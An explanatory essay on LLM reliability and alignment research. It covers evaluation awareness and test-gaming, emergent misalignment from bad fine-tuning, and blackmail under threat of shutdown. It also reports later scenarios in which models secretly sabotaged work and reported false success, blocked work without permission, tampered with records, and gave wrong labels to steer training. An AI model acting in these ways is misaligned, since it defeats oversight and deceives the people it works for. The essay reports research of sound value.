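The critics' best-known evidence comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The researchers compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open scientific project BigScience. Some models had only been pretrained, while others had also had post-training. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and reorganised information such as conference schedules. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and set the temperature to zero.

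The researchers sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where an avoidant answer might be a refusal, an excuse or text that doesn't answer the question. They also surveyed people to give each question a difficulty from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of people expected to fail it. For example, unscrambling "efe" scores 18 and "ngiotuq" scores 50.

Ideally, a model would fail only above some level of difficulty, so that people could trust it with anything easier. The models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, so human judgement is a useful guide, but they also made mistakes on very easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest ones right. The main exception was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe how a user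 who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers can be baffled when it fails at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeeds at "3913 + 92 =".

Post-training greatly reduced avoidance, which almost disappeared in GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance also generally rose little as questions got harder and answers got worse. The phrase "less reliable" in the title rests largely on this result, which is slightly unfair to the newer models. Much of the early models' avoidance was output that nobody could interpret as an answer. Nobody would mistake such output for a correct answer, but it is little evidence that the early models could judge their own limits.

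Zhou and colleagues then asked people to mark the models' answers. The participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are easy to check, came close to being safe, meaning that the models made few errors and people caught most of them. Most participants weren't experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more mistakes in chemistry. But people often use chatbots for subjects they don't know well.

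### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The 32 models didn't use outside tools or write out long reasoning before they answered, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that systems that do either may behave differently. The evidence on later models is patchier.

Gemini 4 Carbon often declines to answer where Claude Fable 5.1 guesses, so making models bigger did not permanently reduce avoidance. Zhou and colleagues suspected that developers were causing the fall in avoidance by penalising hedged answers, and the difference between these two models suggests that developers can choose how readily a model declines.

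Mistakes also seem to have become more predictable in some fields. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability in the light of new evidence) or involved scientific knowledge that is still changing. A teacher could flag many such questions in advance. However, models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so agreement between two models would not have shown that those answers were right.

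*Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each one three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed outright on at least one run. No measure of the task's difficulty could have predicted which run would fail, because the task was the same each time.

### What people expect after one right answer

People usually decide what to trust a model with after seeing a few of its answers. Judging other people from a few answers works fairly well, since someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested whether this approach works with LLMs.

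Researchers asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs they expected to prompt one. People were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. Their revisions were also consistent enough that a small language model, BERT, could predict fairly well when they would occur.

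The models were less consistent. Llama 2 correctly tracked the positions of football players as they swapped places, then failed a nearly identical question. It also correctly identified what David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to pick out the clearly wrong act when one character stabbed someone and another took away his son's games as a punishment.

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show that a more capable model can serve its users worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones too, and it will get those wrong.

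They then scored eight real models on how well people's estimated expectations matched the results. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best, scoring 0.57 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

The gap behind that reversal is tiny, though the reversal is often the headline. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong, and that confidence is a little over 60% for all eight models. The result suggests that GPT-4's mistakes were about as hard to foresee as those of a far weaker model, at least for people who had seen only one answer. It doesn't show that people would be better off with Alpaca, partly because the score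 doesn't account for GPT-4 getting fewer questions wrong. Regular users may learn a model's patterns of error, though a new version can make that knowledge out of date.

### Predictable averages

Defenders can point out that developers predict one property of their models remarkably well. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues described scaling laws, which relate a model's average training penalty, or loss, to its size, its training data and the computing power used. A common form of the law for computing power is

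*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*C*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power, and *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing would remove. Developers estimate *L*₀, *a* and *b* from small models and use them to predict the loss of a much larger one before training it.

But the loss averages the penalty, −ln *p*, over a very large number of tokens. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in each of two places, so its penalty is 0.69 both times. Another model gives the correct token 100% in one place and 25% in the other, so its penalties are 0 and 1.39. Both models average 0.69, so a law that predicts the average can't distinguish the model that is unsure in both places from the one that is perfect in one and usually wrong in the other.

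It is also hard to predict when a skill will appear, because errors compound. By LeCun's formula, a model that gets 80% of tokens right will produce a correct ten-token answer in about 11% of attempts, and one that gets 95% right will do so in about 60%. Steady improvement in token prediction can therefore produce a sudden improvement in a skill, and the timing depends on what the skill requires.

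Zhou and colleagues' 2024 data are consistent with this. Correct answers became more common as developers used more computing power, but incorrect answers didn't become less common, because the models avoided fewer questions. An average error rate is enough for some purposes. A shop can use it to budget compensation for wrong answers without knowing which customers will get them, but a hospital needs to know which patient's answer is wrong.

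### Forecasting individual answers

An outside predictor might help the hospital by estimating the chance of success on each question before the model answers it. Several researchers from the 2024 study have since built one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

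The same scales describe the models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. In the version that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in Nature, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, has a difficulty of about 2, and the model gets 90.5% of that test right. Questions in OlymMATH Hard have a difficulty of about 4 or 5, and it gets 13.3% right. Both tests are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, so a single score for "reasoning" would be little help in predicting how the model will do on the next question.

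To forecast individual answers, the researchers trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models. Each program received the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the question was to guess. The researchers scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher forecast than one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Counting correct forecasts would be misleading because OpenAI's o1, for example, got 84% of the questions right, so a program that always forecast success would be right 84% of the time without identifying any failures.

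The table shows the AUROC for two models and roughly how many of the 1,000 claims the reviewer would have to check, starting with the riskiest, to catch 90 of the 100 mistakes. The estimates assume that the forecasts for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Questions | GPT-4o: AUROC | GPT-4o: claims to check | o1: AUROC | o1: claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.88 | about 400 | 0.85 | about 470 |
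| New tasks | 0.85 | about 470 | 0.81 | about 550 |
| New benchmarks | 0.83 | about 520 | 0.71 | about 710 |

Without a predictor, the reviewer would have to check 900. The forecasts therefore save a lot of work on familiar tasks but much less on unfamiliar ones, especially for o1. Across all 15 models, the average AUROC fell from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A competing predictor trained directly on the question text fell further, from 0.84 to 0.69.

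*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 will perform on new tasks. That figure looks like the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the largest Llama 3.1. If so, it is neither the percentage of forecasts that were correct nor a result for new tasks.

The forecasts were better at predicting how many questions a model would get right than which ones. Even on new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by only about four percentage points on average. Scaling laws are also limited by predicting averages better than individual cases, though the new method narrows that gap considerably.

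Forecasts for reasoning models lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their collection had too few questions hard enough to make such models fail. If they are right, harder questions would improve the forecasts, but researchers would have to keep finding them as models improved. All 15 models are also old, and the collection has few tasks in which an agent acts over many steps. Agents' stated confidence can't make up for this, since Rabanser and colleagues found it a poor guide to which tasks an agent had failed.

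People can predict LLM failures to some extent from a question's difficulty, and a statistical program can do better, so it isn't literally true that nobody can predict them. But the critics' practical argument requires only that the published forecasts aren't good enough to let a company stop checking unfamiliar work, which is true.

### When a model recognises a test

Every method so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing. That assumption is weakest for alignment tests, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Sometimes a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In other cases, researchers find signs of this awareness only in the model's activations.

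The reported rates are high, but they measure different things:

- *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports activations suggesting that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.
- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes a figure of 43% from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. This counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to influence a substantive choice. The rates for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were 32%, 35% and 36%.
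- Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) covers an OpenAI study of six models. In one safety test, they wrote that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of attempts, depending on the model. In comparable real work, they did so in 5% to 24%.

The last figures also show that models sometimes mistake real work for a test. Evaluation awareness has risen in Chinese models too, from almost none to nearly American levels within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

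A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card, reports that when Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6, some bad behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and attempts at misuse. The tests may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it was. But recognising a contrived request may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing that recognition would remove a protection that also works in real use.

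A small experiment on a later model found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

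Older models can also change their answers when told that someone might be watching. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas where a rule conflicted with a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The gap also depended on the combination of model and value, so a test with one value wouldn't reliably predict the result with another.

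OpenAI's study tested whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 points, which is the opposite of what most people fear. The gap seems to come from what the models took the test to be measuring. They succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly identified its purpose, but in only 23% of those where they mistook it for a test of resistance to prompt injection, which means malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. This is presumably because a model that takes a warning for a trick will ignore it. The researchers could match tests to real cases only approximately.

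### What this does to testing before release

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate *m*₁ when it recognises a test and *m*₀ when it doesn't. The developer will observe

*r* × *m*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *m*₀

If *m*₁ is 7%, *m*₀ is 34% and the model recognises 80% of its tests, the developer will see it misbehave in about 12% of them. If the model behaves in use as it does in the tests it doesn't recognise, it will misbehave almost three times as often. If it instead misbehaves more when it recognises a test, as in OpenAI's study, the tests will make it look worse than it is. A developer who knew *r* and *m*₁ could correct for this, but both can change with each new model. cheema therefore objects that Anthropic's latest system card gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

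This affects tests of what a model would do more than tests of what it can do. A model that writes a working exploit in a test can write one, whatever it took the situation to be. A test of what the model would do with that ability is much weaker evidence, because passing may show only that the model behaves well when it recognises a test. A failure may also come from a wrong guess about the test's purpose, as many did in OpenAI's study.

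Developers can make tests more realistic, but a scenario that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae reports that even simulations built from real conversations have this problem, because a model can notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses. OpenAI also uses auditing agents, AI systems that search hard for failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it.

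The most direct solution is to compare tests with records of real use, as OpenAI did. A developer can collect some of these records from its own staff before a public release, but it can't record the situations that only customers create until customers are using the model.

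## Does training give a model values, or only a way of talking?

Marcus complains that language models do harmful things even when developers have told them not to. His complaint rests on the view that a model gets nearly all its abilities from pretraining, and that developers then use post-training to add a habit of saying acceptable things. In an essay about ChatGPT, he wrote that its guardrails were driven "more by text similarity than any true moral calculus". If he is right, a model will behave well in situations that look like its training, but nobody can count on it to do so in others.

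Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, say that giving a model values after pretraining is like putting lipstick on a pig. Pretraining text comes from countless authors, so they describe the resulting model as a mixture of personas, any of which the right prompt can bring out. They think values added later only cover these personas, and that this explains why people can jailbreak leading models so easily. They propose rewriting the pretraining text so that values are part of it from the first token.

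It is hard to say what it would mean for a network to "really" have values, but experiments can settle part of the dispute. An agent acts by writing text, so the same network produces both its remarks about blackmail and any blackmail emails it sends. If training gives it only a way of talking, changing what it says about blackmail should have little effect on whether it writes those emails, and it should behave well mainly in situations similar to its training examples. If training gives it something like values, what it learns from one kind of situation should also affect how it behaves in very different ones.

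### How rewards and written principles change a model

The best-known form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the preference model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

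1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

so a lead of 2 points means that people should pick A about 88% of the time. The preference model then scores the language model's own answers, and these scores serve as the reward in training. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal result gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

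where *p*₀(*y*) is its probability before this training and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model would give a harmful answer to some request 10% of the time and a harmless one the other 90%. If the harmless answer scores 5 points higher and *β* is 1, the harmful answer drops to about 0.07%.

The formula partly supports the critics. It multiplies probabilities that came from pretraining, so a harmful answer can become very rare but never impossible. It also covers only the prompts in the training set. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the changed weights generalise, which no formula predicts.

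Developers can also train models on written principles. Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how Claude should behave and why, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways the company has used it in training. In the first, a language model writes many documents and stories about AI that acts in line with the constitution, and the developers train Claude on these much as they do in pretraining. In the second, Claude drafts a conversation about a hard problem, then rewrites its answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and the finished conversation becomes a training example. The constitution therefore affects Claude's conduct through the changes this text makes to its weights, rather than as a set of rules Claude looks up before it acts.

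A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, only the probabilities of its outputs while the prompt is present. If the instruction "never promise refunds" cuts the chance of a promise from 20% to 0.1% per conversation, a shop with 100,000 conversations will still promise about 100 refunds. A payment program that rejects every refund above a limit has no such failures, because it runs the same check however the customer words the request.

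System prompts can still help a lot. When Claude Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reported that updating the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed the problem. But companies that build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so they would presumably have to add similar instructions themselves.

### Training on bad code

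Critics often cite an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 made-up coding tasks with insecure answers. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice for the version in *Nature*, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But about one in five of its answers to a set of unrelated questions was also misaligned, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical views, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

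*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect as training on insecure code. Each of these datasets caused more misalignment than the insecure code, though this may be because of how the researchers generated the advice. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for developers because filters are more likely to miss subtle errors.

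These results partly support the critics' case, because a few thousand examples were enough to undo much of OpenAI's work on the model's conduct. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces only phrases. The coding tasks never mentioned enslaving anyone, so the training must have changed something more general than a habit of writing bad code.

A common explanation is that the training strengthened a malicious character that would explain the insecure code. This fits one of the original control experiments, in which Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model showed no broad misalignment in their tests.

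### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, re-examined that control and several proposed repairs. They asked both the standard questions and versions reworded to resemble the training data. After training on poisonous recipes for fish dishes, for instance, "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip". For models trained on insecure code, they added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer inside a piece of Python code.

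| Training | Misaligned answers, usual wording | Misaligned answers, wording like the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | 0% | 8.7% on the fishing trip question |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
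| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |

A developer who tested with only the usual wording would have passed all five models. But the last row is much less alarming than the others, because it suggests that plenty of good training after the bad training removes most of the problem. GPT-4o also showed only 0.3% misalignment in the teaching experiment, so the effect varies between models.

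In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, so that the model is less likely to learn it as its normal behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the model its name, using a distinctive answer format from the training. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models hardly ever answered "Hitler", while models trained without the inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was present, the inoculated models gave that answer nearly 100% of the time. They also gave it at a substantial rate under a prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

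This is probably the best evidence for Marcus's remark about text similarity, since the model seems to have responded more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues caution that results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the Hitler persona unless the test prompt closely resembled the inoculation prompt. They also trained the models on a deliberately strange dataset, and ordinary models don't respond this way to such prompts.

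Something similar has happened in training much closer to what companies do. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported misalignment from reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that a program has to pass. They found that the model still misbehaved in some contexts after RLHF, and that inoculation prompting, which told the model that reward hacking was allowed, substantially reduced the broader misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate this kind of training by having GPT-4.1 learn from its own answers instead of another model's. That reduced the misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%, and removed it under two similar prompts.

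### The blackmail tests

The tests that Marcus cited in June 2025 gave models a chance to act as well as talk. Anthropic set up a fictitious company and put models in charge of its email. The Decoder describes a scenario in which the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The set-up also discouraged the model from raising the threat with its human colleagues, so blackmail was one of the few ways left to stop the shutdown. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that the researchers tested 16 models in all. Fortune (2025) reported these blackmail rates:

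| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The 96% comes from a text-only version of the test. A more extreme scenario gave models the chance to kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

These rates show that a model can act against its stated ethics. They don't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in real use, because the researchers designed the situation to make blackmail tempting. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model that called its plan an ethical grey area, acknowledged that it might count as blackmail, and went ahead because its "primary directive is to serve American interests". The model got that goal from its instructions and pursued it in a way that its training should have ruled out.

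Marcus said at the time that "nobody in the industry has a clue how to stop this from happening," but within a year Anthropic had largely stopped it in Claude.

### What brought the rates down

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training rather than from rewards that had accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. When given control of a company's email, the model seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

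That diagnosis is close to what Aydin and colleagues had argued, that old personas reappear wherever the later training is thin. But Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with further training. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
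|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasons in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is what critics would predict. The model saw about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the test tempted it to do, and barely improved. The last row is much harder for them to explain. In those examples the user had the dilemma and Claude was only talking, yet training on them changed what the model did when it was the agent, and took far less text. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When Claude didn't rewrite them to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

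Documents about the constitution also helped, especially when combined with stories about admirable AI. Together, the documents and stories cut blackmail by another experimental model from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the gains from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This is a partial version of what Aydin and colleagues asked for, since the documents resemble pretraining text. But Anthropic added them after pretraining, so a model can evidently get some of the benefit without being trained on good values from the start.

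Anthropic has used these methods on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. Jan Leike, who worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, has argued that alignment increasingly looks solvable. *Alignment is proven tractable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from ordinary use that the problem is tractable, though not solved. Older worries about AI often involved a machine that grants wishes too literally, but present models are good at inferring what people mean and can follow the spirit of a request. In the post's example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog has gone to, and a model suggests asking the parents.

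The example counts against Marcus's claim that Claude "doesn't really understand its instructions". It is weaker evidence about Claude's values, because a con artist also has to understand what people mean.

### Carrying over to new situations

A good test score can be misleading if the model's training resembled the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. The critics' description was largely right for Sonnet 4.5, because training close to the test had improved its score much more than its behavior.

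Kutasov and colleagues therefore prefer training that doesn't resemble the test. Their model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, even against models given many times more training on scenarios like the test. This is real evidence that the training carries over to other situations, though within a limited range. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that, and they say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm on its own.

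In a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations by inventing new scenarios and repeatedly refining the ones that produced interesting failures. The failure rates can't be used to rank the models, because the scenarios were tuned on particular models. The agent scenarios also had only 20 runs per model.

In one test, an AI company planned to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, and the agent running the experiment had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing the key data with zeros and then reporting success. None of the Claude models secretly sabotaged the work, but Opus 4.6 blocked or altered it without permission in 13 runs and told the team. Opus 4.7 did so in two.

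In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup wanted help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13. Opus 4.6 did so in eight, Opus 4.8 in one and Sonnet 4.6 in none. Here, the newer Claude models' training seems to have carried over fairly well.

It carried over in an unwelcome way when Claude had to grade other models. Developers use LLMs to label transcripts, and the labels can decide what goes into later training. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. The judge had to say only whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". They then varied one sentence about what would happen to the transcripts:

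| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels: Mythos Preview | Wrong labels: Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training will discourage conduct labelled non-compliant | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Training will discourage conduct labelled compliant | 16.7% | 3.3% |

In one case, Mythos Preview reasoned that the literal answer was "non-compliant", noted that this label would train future models not to refuse, and answered "compliant". Other developers' models gave wrong labels in about 1% to 14% of calls under the first condition. But the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so this doesn't show that the other models are better judges in general.

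Part of the problem was the vague question, which let some judges argue that a model that refuses an unethical order is following higher instructions. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but in most of its other calls it gave no valid label, usually because it refused. Opus 4.8 gave the right label in 92.2% of calls. When judges were allowed to decline the original vague question, most Claude judges usually did, but Opus 4.8 still gave a wrong label in 16.7% of calls.

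This is hard to describe as only a way of talking, because the judge's answer was a single label that changed with the moral consequences the prompt described. Claude's training appears to have produced a preference strong enough to override a simple factual instruction. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should not try to influence training in ways its developers haven't approved, so the result is still a failure of alignment. Marcus's practical conclusion can therefore be right where his explanation is wrong, since a model can have something that works like values and still not do as it should.

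### Do stated values stay the same?

A person who claims to value honesty should give much the same answer however someone words the question, but models often don't. Kutasov and colleagues found that, after training on the constitution, a model gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". The gap remained in Opus 4.5, and they take it as a sign that the model hasn't fully adopted the character of Claude. The experiment on everyday dilemmas provides similar evidence, since models followed rules more often when told that someone might be watching.

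A model's conduct can also vary when the wording of the task stays much the same. In one run of the startup scenario, GPT-5.5 sent misleading notices to investors and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to falsify the board minutes. In another, it discovered the fraud and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he told it to stop. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid both helping with illegal conduct and acting as a vigilante, and the model should have refused to go on.

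The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book discusses this inconsistency in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* and offers two explanations for jailbreaks. The jailbreak text may somehow change the model's preferences, or the model may have a steady preference for playing whatever character fits the text. The second explanation would account for much of the evidence, including the effect of changing Claude's name and the odd responses to prompts about roleplay. It would also mean that something consistent underlies the model's behavior, but not the values the developers wanted.

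*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that more capable models chose more consistently. A consistent model that prefers A to B and B to C, for example, also prefers A to C, and its choices fit a single scale of how much it values each outcome. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding can be true alongside the evidence above, because a model may rank outcomes coherently when it answers one type of question and have a different but also coherent ranking in another role. Consistent choices between described outcomes also don't show that a model would act on those preferences with real tools.

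Another page on the book's website, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, argues that a model's answers about whether it is friendly are therefore poor evidence that it is. Its example is chatbots that feed a user's delusions, even though the same models will say that doing so is harmful. That is a fair criticism of judging a model by interviewing it. But across the experimental models in *Teaching Claude Why*, those that gave better answers to open questions about their values also tended to blackmail less. So for models with this kind of training, at least, what they say about their values is some evidence of how they act.

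### Anthropic's own risk ratings

Anthropic rates the alignment risk of each new model, which is roughly the risk that it does serious harm by acting against what people want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its assessment largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated "very low". Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the full rating as very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic rated the risk of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

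The "low" rating for Opus 5.5 is weak evidence of a step in the wrong direction, because it is one word in a summary. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" because it didn't match the detailed section.

A rating can also get worse while behavior improves. If a new model misbehaves half as often but could do three times as much damage when it does, the expected harm rises by half. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks this is the general trend, with alignment techniques improving more slowly than capabilities. For the same reason, the comparison with Fable 5 behind Opus 5's rating wouldn't justify giving Fable 5's rating to a more capable model, even one that behaved exactly as well.

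The ratings also depend on the evidence that critics dispute. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Anthropic added two ways a model might cause harm, undermining research at other AI companies and undermining decisions by major governments. Anthropic then discounted both because the model had shown little tendency towards such behaviour. This is reasonable if good conduct in tests carries over to those situations. Opus 4.8's good conduct did carry over to the startup scenario, but when it had to label transcripts under a vague rubric, one sentence about future training made most of its answers wrong.

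## When a model misbehaves, is it confused or pursuing a wrong goal?

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it receives words in chunks rather than letter by letter. When Claude Mythos Preview had to label a transcript, it worked out the correct label in its reasoning but gave the opposite one because of how the label would affect future models. Better spelling would have prevented the first error but not the second, because Claude Mythos Preview had already found the correct answer.

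Critics of AI disagree about which of these failures to fear. Marcus thinks models misbehave mainly because they don't understand their instructions or the world. Yudkowsky and Soares fear systems that understand both very well but pursue other goals.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If Marcus is right, a system with a better grasp of the world would be safer, and until someone builds one, people should keep LLMs away from jobs where a blunder does serious harm. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a better grasp of the world makes a system with a wrong goal more dangerous, so developers have to get the goal right first. Testing is also easier if Marcus is right, because a confused model will probably blunder in tests too, while a model with a wrong goal might behave well until misbehaving would serve that goal.

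Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher now at Anthropic, made that last point in 2023, when he proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence. People who fear a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips assume that a smarter machine will also be more single-minded. He doubted this, because people are the smartest animals and often undermine their own plans. He asked some colleagues to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as smarter were also ranked as less coherent.

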